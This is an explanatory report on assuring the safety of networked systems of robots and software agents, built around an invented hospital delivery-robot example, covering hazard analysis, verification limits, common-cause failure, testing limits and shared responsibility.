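# Safety Assurance of Networked Systems Built from Cooperating Machines and Software Agents

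## What safety assurance requires, and what networking and agents change

Safety assurance uses argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Aviation, railways, nuclear power and medicine depend on it, and regulators in many fields require it in writing. Its usual methods suit a machine that has one manufacturer and a known place of use, and that does not change after it is designed. Many systems that now need assurance instead connect machines and programs from several companies over a network, and some of the programs choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. This makes it harder to check how the whole system will behave and to decide who is responsible when it causes harm.

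### From hazard to evidence in a fixed machine

A laboratory centrifuge spins blood samples at high speed under a lid, and a technician who opens the lid too soon can put a hand into the turning rotor. Assurance starts from the hazard, which *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines as a system state that leads to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions. Here the hazard is a turning rotor with the lid free to open, and the worst-case condition is a technician reaching in. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) follows the looser vocabulary of ISO/IEC Guide 51, in which a hazard is any potential source of harm, so the spinning rotor would itself count. Thomas's definition is more useful to the designer because it identifies a state that the design can prevent. The rotor has to spin, but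 the designer can keep the lid from opening while it does.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technicians pull at the lid too early 200 times a year, and that without a lock one pull in ten would injure a hand, causing 20 injuries a year. If the laboratory will tolerate one such injury in 500 years, or 0.002 a year, the lock may fail on at most 0.002 ÷ 20, or 1 in 10,000, of those pulls.

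The hazard has now become a requirement with two parts. The lid must stay locked until the rotor has almost stopped, and the lock must fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts to open the lid early. In functional-safety standards, the first part is a "safety function" and the second is a "safety integrity level", which grades the confidence that the function will work. An engineer then checks the function against guidewords such as "none", "too early" and "too late". Under "too early", the engineer might find that the speed sensor reads zero when its wire breaks, which would unlock the lid while the rotor is at full speed. The remedy is to design the system to treat a broken wire as a sign that the rotor is turning.

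Verification is checking that the centrifuge meets this specification. The engineer traces the circuit, cuts the sensor wire on the bench and sets up a rig that pulls the lid. If the rig makes 30,000 pulls without a failure, the engineer can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 10,000, provided that the rig's pulls resemble those in the laboratory. Such testing is impractical for much rarer failures, so the engineer has to rely more on analysis of the design.

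Validation checks whether the specification is right for the intended use. Suppose the power fails while a centrifuge is spinning, the samples are urgent, and a technician uses the manual release that the maker provided for servicing. The lock has met its specification, but the technician's hand is still in the rotor. The IET gives the example of the rule "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which seems complete but doesn't cover a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through.

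The safety case combines all this into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines that context as "a given application in a given environment". If the laboratory moves the centrifuge into a van, someone has to redo part of the argument.

### What the procedure takes for granted

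These steps all depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook in so small a machine. The engineer had a complete specification before the assessment began. According to the thesis *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, existing methods fail for systems that connect to one another while they run because those methods presume a fully specified and configured system. The engineer also knew that the centrifuge ended at its casing and its plug. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) opens its list of questions with "What is the system?" and raises the concern that people draw the boundary too narrowly.

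Changes were also controlled. Engineers analysed how a faster motor would affect the lock before fitting it, and the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 requires this kind of impact analysis. Finally, a single body, the manufacturer, was responsible for the whole machine. It held the drawings and the list of hazards, and could recall the machine.

Few real products fully satisfy all of this. Even a centrifuge contains a bought-in sensor, which the supplier may change. The procedure still works when departures are small because somebody can usually find them and work out their effect.

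### A hospital with delivery robots

Hospitals already run machines for which the departures are large. Changi General Hospital in Singapore began to use robots in 2015 and had to build dedicated lifts that could communicate with them, as Wong (2022) reported in *New software enables different robots to communicate with each other*. It later turned to shared software for a mixed fleet. The hospital's briefing for suppliers, *Robotics Middleware For Healthcare (RoMi-H) Empanelment Program 2025* (2025), lists the difficulties of running several fleets: robots that do not communicate with medical devices or building systems, lifts and doors, moving crowds, and a growing reliance on the network. *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*, from the trade outlet Robotics 24/7, adds that robots from different vendors waiting to enter or leave a lift register each other only as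 obstacles.

The following example of an invented hospital combines these difficulties. Low carts from one maker carry linen and meals, and locked cabinets on wheels from another carry medicines and blood. A route planner assigns corridors and lifts, and it runs on virtual servers that the hospital rents from a cloud company. The hospital network carries the planner's messages along with phone calls and medical scans. Staff type orders to a chatbot. The hospital's own engineering department combined the parts, so it is the integrator.

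One hazard is a blocked corridor outside the resuscitation room. Both makers verified their robots against sound specifications and correctly showed that they stop when something is in front of them. One evening, a robot cart meets a robot cabinet in the narrow part of the corridor, each stops for the other, and neither moves again. The blockage is emergent behaviour, meaning it arises from the interaction between the robots and is not found in either one alone.

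| Feature | What it can look like in the hospital | Assumption it weakens most |
|---|---|---|
| Networking | An instruction to clear the corridor waits behind a large scan file | A known boundary |
| Virtualisation | The cloud company moves the planner to a busier computer overnight | Controlled changes |
| Several suppliers | One maker alters its robots' stopping distance, and nobody tells the other | One body that answers for the whole |
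| Swarms | Robots that give way by local rules jam a junction | A complete specification |
| Software agents | The chatbot turns "the usual for bay 4" into an order that nobody foresaw | A complete specification |

**Networking** makes a robot's safety depend on whether messages arrive in time and on what else is using the network. The hazard analysis for a hospital's delivery robots must now include the radiology department's file transfers, which an analyst would not think to check, and outsiders who could flood the network. Jaradat, Sljivo and colleagues point out in *Challenges of Safety Assurance for Industry 4.0* that security risks tend to change faster than safety risks, and that a networked factory may have to reconfigure after a breach in ways that undermine its safety case.

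**Virtualisation** means running software on simulated machines that share physical computers, called hosts. The hospital might rent a main planner and a backup, each unavailable one-thousandth of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together one-millionth of the time. But if the cloud company puts both on one host, and that host causes a tenth of each planner's downtime, both are down together about one ten-thousandth of the time, a hundred times more than the hospital calculated. This is a common-cause failure, and the hospital's diagram of two separate servers would not show it. The company can also move a running planner to another host, which can change how quickly it responds even though its code stays the same. The hospital may not learn of this change, so it may not assess it as a centrifuge maker would assess a new motor.

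When a system has **several suppliers**, knowledge of it is scattered among them. Jaradat and colleagues hold that no single party can then build the whole safety case, so they divide the work. A component supplier states which properties it assures, under what conditions, and how the component may fail. A service provider, such as the cloud company, does the same and keeps an up-to-date description of how its service interacts with the other parts. The integrator must be ready to show that every permitted configuration is acceptably safe. The number of configurations grows quickly. If both robot makers support three software versions each and the planner has four, the hospital has 36 combinations to consider, even without a lift.

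Contracts, which state what a component guarantees under given assumptions, make this more manageable. Jaradat and colleagues note that contracts help mainly with verification. Each new arrangement of the parts can still bring new hazards, and people may have to repeat much of the hazard analysis by hand to find them. The hospital's cart and cabinet, for example, each met a contract to stop for obstacles, but there was no requirement that one of them then move. Some researchers propose shifting part of the checking to run-time certificates, whose conditions the systems check as they join and operate.

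**Swarms** make this harder. A swarm is a group of many agents that produce a joint result through local interaction, with no central controller directing each step. The hospital's robots are not a swarm while the planner directs them, but they come close when the network drops and they settle right of way among themselves. The specification for each robot may not cover what twelve of them do at a junction. Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) sets objectives for a "platform", which typically means an individual vehicle and not a swarm of cooperating ones. That limit is reasonable, but the robots' joint behaviour at the junction then has to be assured some other way. The IET's *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems* states that nobody can claim confidence in the safety of a complex system without understanding its emergent properties.

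**Software agents** replace people whom safety cases used to rely on. Faulkner and Nicholson (2023), in *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, observe that the participants in complex systems have historically been users, and that software agents will probably take over these roles. They ask how engineers can assure one agent, then several that interact, and how to treat single-point and common-cause failures among them. In the hospital, a porter used to read each request and might have noticed that bay 4 was empty, a check that no specification listed because a sensible person made it unprompted.

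The chatbot is a language-model agent if its large language model plans a step, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats, which is the loop described in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). That report, written for the Australian government, gives an example close to the hospital's. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate free-text request that omits the departure city and the cabin class. A second agent fills the gaps with what is usually right, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. The remedy is a form with named fields, which blocks the booking until someone fills in any empty field. A hospital order form could likewise hold back a robot when the ward is missing, but it would not catch a ward that the chatbot had filled in wrongly.

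According to that report, failures of interacting agents do not always break down into failures of single agents, so checking each agent separately can miss them. The report also explains that the controls available depend on who governs the agents. If the hospital runs them all, it can impose the form. If the pharmacy's wholesaler replaces its order clerk with its own agent, the hospital will be dealing with an agent it does not control, possibly without noticing. Such arrangements were still unusual in mid-2026. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents by design outside software development, and customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. The order-taking chatbot is therefore closer to current practice than a hospital full of negotiating agents.

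The older discipline is still useful here. *The Safety of Autonomy* argues that established principles, such as searching for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, though the methods need additions or revision. With the rented planners, the hospital can identify the shared host by asking an old question, which is what the main planner and its backup have in common. But it is difficult for the hospital to get the answer from the cloud company and to know that it still holds the following week.

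### Four senses of responsibility

If the blocked corridor delays the resuscitation team and the delay harms a patient, the question "Who was responsible?" has at least four meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate them with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

To be causally responsible for an outcome is to have contributed to it, whether or not one is to blame. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something is a cause by asking if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the corridor, the set might contain the cart's stop, the cabinet's stop, the narrow passage and the late instruction to clear it. If any one of these were absent, the team would get through, other things being equal. All four are therefore causes, and the test does not rank them.

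Role responsibility is the set of duties that a person or organisation has because of its position. Porter and colleagues say each duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. *What's my role?* (2024) draws on earlier work to describe how the allocation of duties can go wrong, including when duties are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. If no one had the job of testing carts against cabinets, that duty was unassigned. If the hospital and the cloud company both monitored the planner, each might have relied on the other to raise the alarm.

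A person is morally responsible for a result only if they helped cause it, could have acted otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are to blame only if they also fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. An engineer who saw two robots lock together in a trial and did nothing is more open to blame than one whom the makers never told about the robots' stopping rules, though both may have helped cause the delay.

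Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without contributing causally. These positions are consistent if the causal condition applies to the employee who did the harm and the law then holds the employer liable.

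In Porter and colleagues' scheme, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot hold duties, deserve blame or be liable, so an inquiry has to look beyond the chatbot. The actors in the scheme are AI systems, individual people and institutions. Porter and colleagues mention swarms as a possible addition but leave them out to keep the scheme usable. An analyst who applies it to the corridor therefore has to list the cart and the cabinet separately, although neither caused the blockage alone.

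### What different kinds of evidence can show

A formal proof could establish that the robots never block the corridor, given a model in which, for example, every message arrives within a second. The proof holds for every case the model covers, but it doesn't show that the hospital's network fits the model. A simulation covers only a sample of cases, but it can include crowds and faults that a proof could not handle, and it can show roughly how often trouble arises under the conditions its builders chose. Engineering trials use real robots on a real network, but usually only a few robots for a short time. Controlled experiments are better at isolating a cause. For example, researchers can send the same orders as free text and on a form, then compare the number of wrong deliveries, though the difference may be smaller or larger with real staff on a real ward.

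Accident investigations reconstruct one event in depth, including the duties that nobody held, but they cannot show how often such events happen. They also have to separate causation from blame. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England, which runs the country's health service, advises investigators to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with liability. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, because causing a harm is never enough by itself to make anyone liable. Incident reports from working systems prove that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, but the number of reports depends on who notices the failures and who chooses to publish them. Statutes, contracts and court rulings settle who must answer for a harm in a given jurisdiction, but a hospital that won its case against the cloud company could still have a cart and a cabinet that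 block the corridor.

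## What theory says about verifying composed systems

A proof about the hospital's corridor has to cover every combination of states the robots could be in. *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* (German and Sistla, 1992) defines the global state of such a system as the list of its members' individual states. If a model gives each robot 20 possible states, such as waiting for a lift or standing still behind an obstacle, two robots have 20 × 20 = 400 joint states, and ten have 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³.

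Engineers call this growth state explosion, and it limits model checking, in which a program explores the joint states of a system and checks them against a specification. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gave an efficient method, whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of joint states and the links between them. Even so, at an assumed million states a second, checking ten robots would take about four months, and adding an eleventh would extend that to six and a half years. Real tools take less time because robots cannot reach many of the combinations, but each new robot still multiplies the work.

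### Proofs for any number of robots

A hospital that expects to buy more robots would like one proof that covers every fleet size. The search for any one size is finite, as Esparza (2014) points out in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, but checking sizes one at a time never covers them all. Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every design whether it works at every size.

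Esparza sketches why no tool can determine, for every component program, whether systems built from any number of copies are safe. The argument uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. No program can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever finish. A small program can simulate a single cell of the tape by storing the cell's symbol, whether the machine's reading head is there and, if so, the machine's state, and by exchanging messages with the cells to its left and right. A row of N copies can then reproduce any computation that needs N cells. If the machine finishes, a long enough row will reach the finishing state, and if it never finishes, no row will. If the finishing state is defined as unsafe, a tool that could verify rows of every length could therefore also determine whether any such machine finishes,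 which no program can do.

This rules out a tool that can determine, for every fleet design, whether it works at every size, though a mathematician can still prove that a particular design does. Researchers have responded by restricting the designs or leaving out some of the detail.

One approach uses symmetry. If the robots are identical, it doesn't matter which of them is waiting at the lift, so the model only has to count how many are in each state. For ten robots with 20 states each, this reduces about 10¹³ joint states to 20,030,010. Treating robots as anonymous also rules out the tape construction, in which each cell must be able to identify its neighbours. Esparza describes a proof that, for anonymous robots that broadcast to one another, it is decidable whether any robot can reach an unsafe state in a fleet of any size. However, the worst-case time grows faster than a tower of exponentials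 whose height increases with the size of the program.

The computation needed for verification depends heavily on how the robots communicate. German and Sistla studied processes that communicate in pairs. When all the processes were identical, they could check the behaviour of each one in time polynomial in the size of its program. When they added one controller, roughly equivalent to the hospital's route planner, the time became double exponential. They also asked whether some number of processes could deadlock, as the cart and the cabinet did. They showed that this question is also decidable, but as hard as a problem they expected to require much more computation.

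Abstraction deliberately leaves out detail. For example, a model might record only whether each state holds no robots, one robot or several. With 20 states this gives at most 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, descriptions. That is more than the number of exact counts for ten robots, but the limit is the same for a fleet of any size. Because two robots and twelve are both recorded as "several", checking the model may turn up a jam that could never happen, and an engineer then has to refine the model. Clarke, Talupur and Veith (2006) combined this kind of counting with logical statements about the processes to reduce unbounded systems to finite ones that an ordinary model checker could handle.

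A third approach is to find a cutoff, a fleet size beyond which no new kind of fault can appear. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, a survey by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, gives several. For processes in a ring that pass round a token carrying no information, the cutoff is between two and five members, depending on the property. If each process may act when at least one other is in a given state, the cutoff is the number of states plus two. A cutoff makes the task finite, but it can still be large. Robots of this second kind with 20 states each would need checking in fleets of up to 22, which have about 4 × 10²⁸ joint states, or 2 × 10¹¹ if the model only counts how many robots are in each state.

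These results also depend on narrow assumptions. Bloem and colleagues report that the problem becomes undecidable again if the token can carry a value, even in a ring where the token travels only one way. The hospital's robots come from two makers, have individual numbers and send messages containing ward names, so none of these cutoffs applies directly. Researchers who prove properties of vehicle platoons and robot swarms have to find other suitable restrictions.

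Decidability also depends on the kind of property. In logic, a safety property means that something bad never happens, such as two robots colliding, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as every robot getting through. Bloem and colleagues report that safety properties are decidable for broadcast systems and liveness properties are not. The word "safety" is misleading here, because two robots that stand facing each other forever satisfy the safety property even if they block the way to the resuscitation room.

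### Reasoning from contracts

Engineers can avoid many of the joint states by proving something about each component separately and combining the results. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, and the contracts that Jaradat and colleagues recommend for systems with several suppliers depend on it. In its simplest form the rule is:

1. Component M guarantees A, whatever its surroundings do.
2. Component N guarantees G whenever A holds.
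3. Therefore M and N, running together, guarantee G.

If each component has 1,000 states, two separate checks cover about 2,000 states, whereas a joint check might have to cover a million.

Let M be the hospital's network and N the delivery cart. The goal G is that the cart stops within 1.2 metres of where it was when the planner sent a stop message. The network's supplier guarantees A, that messages arrive within 0.5 seconds. The cart moves at 1 metre a second and needs another 0.6 metres to brake, so it travels at most 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 metres after the message is sent, and G holds.

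Suppose the supplier measured the half-second on a quiet network and did not say so. When the radiology department sends a large scan, the stop message takes 2 seconds, and the cart travels 2.6 metres. The cart's part of the proof is still valid. The mistake is in step 1, because the network guaranteed A only while traffic was light, and the rule requires a guarantee without conditions. Nobody could have found this mistake by studying the cart. To repair the proof, the integrator must either show that traffic always stays light or reserve capacity for stop messages.

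A circular argument can fail even when every assumption is written down. Suppose the cart's maker guarantees that the cart will eventually move off if the cabinet does, and the cabinet's maker guarantees the reverse. Both contracts are satisfied if neither robot ever moves, because each has to move only if the other does. An engineer who uses each guarantee to supply the other's assumption will wrongly conclude that both robots move.

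*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives conditions under which circular reasoning is sound. Suppose that each of two robots starts in its own half of a corridor, and that at each moment it stays there provided the other has done so up to the moment before. Neither robot can be the first to cross, so neither ever crosses. This argument works because a broken safety property is always broken at some first moment. It does not work for liveness properties, such as the requirement that a robot eventually move, because a robot that never moves breaks that requirement at no particular moment.

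### Agreement without deadlines

The two robots might exchange messages to agree which of them should reverse. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that this can fail in an asynchronous network, where there is no upper limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a machine may run. They considered machines that must all choose the same one of two values, when one machine may fail without warning. They showed that every protocol for this task that makes no random choices has some possible run in which the machines never decide, even if the network eventually delivers every message correctly.

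The difficulty is that a silent machine may have stopped or may only be slow. Call a situation "open" if the protocol could still end in either decision. The proof has two parts:

- **Some starting situation is open.** If none were, one could change the machines' initial preferences one at a time until the outcome switched. At the switch, two starting situations would differ in a single machine's preference and lead to opposite decisions. But if that machine stopped at once, the others could not tell the two situations apart, so they could not decide differently.
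- **The situation can stay open.** From any open situation, the network can deliver any waiting message at a moment that leaves the situation open. If it keeps doing this, every message arrives, no machine fails, and nobody ever decides.

The bad run requires a very unlucky order of deliveries, and the theorem gives no probability for it. But the theorem does mean that an engineer who wants a guaranteed decision has to assume something about timing. In a synchronous system, where message delays and machine speeds have known limits, a machine that misses its deadline must have failed, and some protocols always reach agreement. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, extended the impossibility result by examining several timing conditions separately. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*,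 then studied cases between synchronous and fully asynchronous systems. In one of them, the limits exist but the designer doesn't know them, and a machine can wait longer in each round until its timeout exceeds the true delay.

Their paper won a prize in 2007. The citation, *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing*, credits it with helping people to understand that a protocol can preserve safety at all times and make progress when the system is stable. This suits a database, which can wait, but it suits the hospital poorly if the system is unstable on the evening of the emergency. The protocol would never send both robots into the passage, but it might leave both outside it, in the way. The hospital needs a known limit on delay or a rule that requires no agreement. "Carts reverse for cabinets" is such a rule, though it does not help when two carts meet.

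### Redundancy and shared causes

A second controller protects against the failure of the first, but a cause that disables both can undo much of the benefit. Suppose each controller fails on 0.001 of requests. If the failures were independent, both controllers would fail together on 10⁻⁶ of requests. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each controller's failures come from a shared cause, such as the loss of a common power supply. That cause disables both on 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ of requests. The remaining failures, if independent, coincide on 0.00095², or about 9 × 10⁻⁷, of requests. The total is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 50 times the figure for independent controllers.

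Adding a third controller hardly helps if the shared cause disables it too. The joint failure probability would fall to 10⁻⁹ if the controllers failed independently, but the shared cause keeps it at about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Finding and removing the shared cause would help more.

Buying controllers from separate suppliers removes some shared causes of failure, but not all. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million randomly generated inputs. The programs failed on average only about seven times in 10,000, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 130 expected if failures were independent.

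The students' programs failed together even though the students did not copy from one another. Eckhardt and Lee had suggested in 1985 that this can happen because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those, independently of the other programs, and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.001 of all inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all inputs, which is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

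Knight and Leveson studied students solving one small problem, so their results cannot be used to estimate the percentage of shared failures at a hospital with robots from two makers. Real suppliers may differ more in training and method than the students did, or they may buy the same sensor. The experiment does show that separate development is not enough to justify multiplying the failure probabilities, and the same doubt applies to chatbots that use similar language models. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that diverse components usually make a system more reliable. They argue that it is not feasible to validate complete independence in a particular case, but that tests can detect its absence and support modest confidence in it.

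### How much testing can establish

Independence is hard to validate because of a general limit on testing. If a system fails on each trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n separate trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below p, an engineer needs that chance to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p trials without a failure. The figure of 30,000 pulls on the centrifuge's lid came from this calculation. Confirming that two controllers fail together less than once in a million requests would take about 3 million trials.

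Each trial also has to resemble real use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the tester must draw cases at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system, the rig must reproduce the real surroundings, and some reliable method must determine whether each trial succeeded. The first condition alone is hard to meet for a hospital corridor, because the description has to include visitors, spilled water and the radiology department.

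The target for a commercial aircraft is about one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flying hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines what long testing can establish for such systems. If an engineer begins with no reason to favour one failure rate over another and then sees t hours without failure, the chance of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). When s equals t, this is one half. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that supporting the aircraft target with such evidence alone would take about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

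Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and they checked whether other statistical methods could avoid the problem. Extrapolating from the decline in failures as programmers fixed faults still required far too much testing at very low failure rates. Running several versions of the program at once depended on the assumption that they fail independently, which would itself take too much testing to confirm.

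### Updates and old evidence

All of this assumes that the tested system is the one in use. A changed program may contain a new fault, so a cautious engineer restarts the count of trials after each change. In a system with many suppliers, this takes a lot of testing. The hospital had 36 combinations of software versions, and one more version from the cart's maker would add 12. Testing each new combination 30,000 times would take 360,000 trials, or 250 days on a rig that runs one trial a minute, day and night. The maker may release another version before those trials are finished.

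Some of the evidence gathered before an update still applies afterward, since most updates leave most of a program unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good record with earlier, similar products could make up for missing tests of a new one, and thought it could support only modest claims.

Testing can support stronger claims when combined with confidence from other sources, such as a careful analysis of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method for this called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an engineer is 95 per cent confident that the software has no relevant faults, and assumes the least favourable failure rate in case it does. After n hours without failure, the chance of it running another 10n hours without failure is at least 96 per cent. For an engineer with no prior confidence, the chance is 1 in 11, or 9 per cent, using the formula t/(t + s),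 where t is the number of hours already run without failure and s is the number of further hours.

The prior confidence accounts for nearly all of that improvement. Before any testing, the engineer thought there was at least a 95 per cent chance of no failures, and the n hours raised this by about one percentage point. An update can therefore lower the guaranteed figure more by weakening the analysis than by making the old test hours irrelevant. If the engineer is only 50 per cent confident that the updated program has no faults, the figure falls to about 60 per cent, even if all the old test hours still count.

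The same method lets evidence accumulate in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type may need assurance for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime but only 10⁵ hours in its first year, when few are flying. With strong prior confidence, 10⁴ hours of testing can support the first year, and that year's experience can support the next. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, has criticised bootstrapping that relies on tests and accumulated experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it if there is justified confidence beforehand, and they agree with him that early users face greater risk.

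Bootstrapping also requires the future to resemble the past, so Bloomfield and Rushby name software updates among the things that an assurance case must address. The method suits an aircraft whose software changes rarely and under strict control, but it is much weaker for a hospital whose cloud company, robot makers and chatbot supplier all make changes on their own schedules. However, a statistical model by Peter Bishop, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, indicates that under plausible assumptions, finding faults and repairing them through updates makes a fleet substantially safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

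One way to keep evidence valid through an update is to make safety depend on a small part that does not change. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something close to this for systems that use machine learning, mainly because nobody understands how a learned component works well enough to supply the prior confidence that the calculation needs. They propose trusting such components as little as possible and surrounding them with guards, which are simpler parts that check the system's behaviour as it runs and intervene when necessary. They contrast this "dependability perspective" with a "trustworthiness perspective", which seeks assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, testing and restriction.

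The clearest example is an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a defined volume of airspace. Whatever the learned controller does, a conventional navigation system can check the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the aircraft approaches it. The hospital could keep its carts out of the operating theatres in the same way, and most of the evidence for that guard would still hold if the planner's software were replaced.

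Guards are less convincing where the hazard is harder to detect. A guard that must recognise a person in a crowd may itself need machine learning, and then it needs assurance too. A simpler guard can stop the cart for any obstacle, but that is how the corridor became blocked. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within limits, and a third shuts it down. Assurance depends on the shutdown system, and the other two make it less likely to be needed. This works well for a reactor because shutting down is safe. In the corridor, stopping is part of the hazard, so at least one layer must be able to move a robot out of the way.

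### From the model to the building

The impossibility results limit the hospital less than they may seem to. The hospital owns a fixed number of robots, so the undecidability result applies only if it wants a proof for every possible fleet. Its network may also deliver messages quickly enough for agreement to be routine. In both cases, the theorem shows which assumption somebody has to justify with evidence from the building.

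Sometimes it is easier to change the building. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, also by Bloomfield and Rushby, notes that engineers may constrain the world to match their models, for example by making a system synchronous. If the hospital reserved regular time slots for stop messages, the network would guarantee the half-second limit in the cart's proof, and a radiology scan could no longer delay a stop message past that limit.

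Even when the model is correct, the specification may be wrong. According to the same paper, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. In the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor. The aviation industry spends heavily on verification, so it would be unwise to assume that a hospital integrator will also make mistakes only in the requirements.

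Requirements are particularly hard to write for systems of agents. In *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, Winikoff (2012) observes that requiring something to happen "eventually", which is easy to express in logic, can be too weak, because people usually want it reasonably soon. It can also be too strong, because a closed bridge may make a parcel undeliverable. For the corridor, someone has to decide how many seconds a robot may stand outside the resuscitation room and what it should do if the lift is broken. Similarly, no one can prove that the chatbot responds correctly to "the usual for bay 4" when bay 4 is empty until someone decides what counts as a correct response.

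## What philosophy and formal models say about shared responsibility

If nobody at the hospital decided how long a robot may stand outside the resuscitation room, and a blockage there harms a patient, a dozen people may have contributed without any of them seeming answerable. Philosophers have described two ways this can happen: many people may each have contributed a little, or a machine may have learned to behave in a way that nobody could foresee. People often confuse the two because both leave a harm with no obvious culprit. Good records can reveal a neglected duty in the first case, but in the second they cannot make up for the lack of foresight.

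### Too many contributors

When many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands and rejected the two usual answers to it. The hierarchical answer holds whoever is at the top responsible, which in the hospital could be a chief executive who has never heard of the robots. The collective answer holds everyone responsible, including a nurse who complained about the robots. Thompson preferred to judge each person by whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily. In the hospital, this might hold a manager responsible for cancelling a joint trial of carts and cabinets, and excuse a technician who could not have known about the cancellation.

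Thompson also wanted organisations to prevent the problem. *What's my role?* reports that he later proposed adding oversight bodies and assigning conflicting duties to different holders.

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the problem to software and added three more barriers to accountability. These are bugs, the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership without liability, as listed in Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case about a radiotherapy machine. If people regard bugs as inevitable, nobody has to answer for them, and a company can own a program while refusing to answer for what it does. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Nissenbaum and three co-authors applied the same four barriers to machine learning. *What's my role?* points out that the excuse about bugs is weaker for safety-critical systems, because their makers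 are expected to look for bugs and include evidence of the search in the safety case.

### Machines that nobody can predict

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a difficulty that would remain even if a machine had one maker and one operator. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. The maker of a machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that sets out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

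Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The operator did not tell the lift to leave him there. The manufacturer built the lift correctly, but it has since changed its own settings. A mathematician might prove that it will eventually minimise the overall waiting time, but nobody can predict what it will do on a particular morning. Because it learns by trial and error, its mistakes are part of how it works, not a manufacturing defect.

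The argument is strongest when everyone has behaved well. Matthias also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. A healthy patient who is told they have cancer is harmed, but more care would not close this gap, because the designers chose correctly and the program exists because no expert is there to check its results. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that its traditional ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail.

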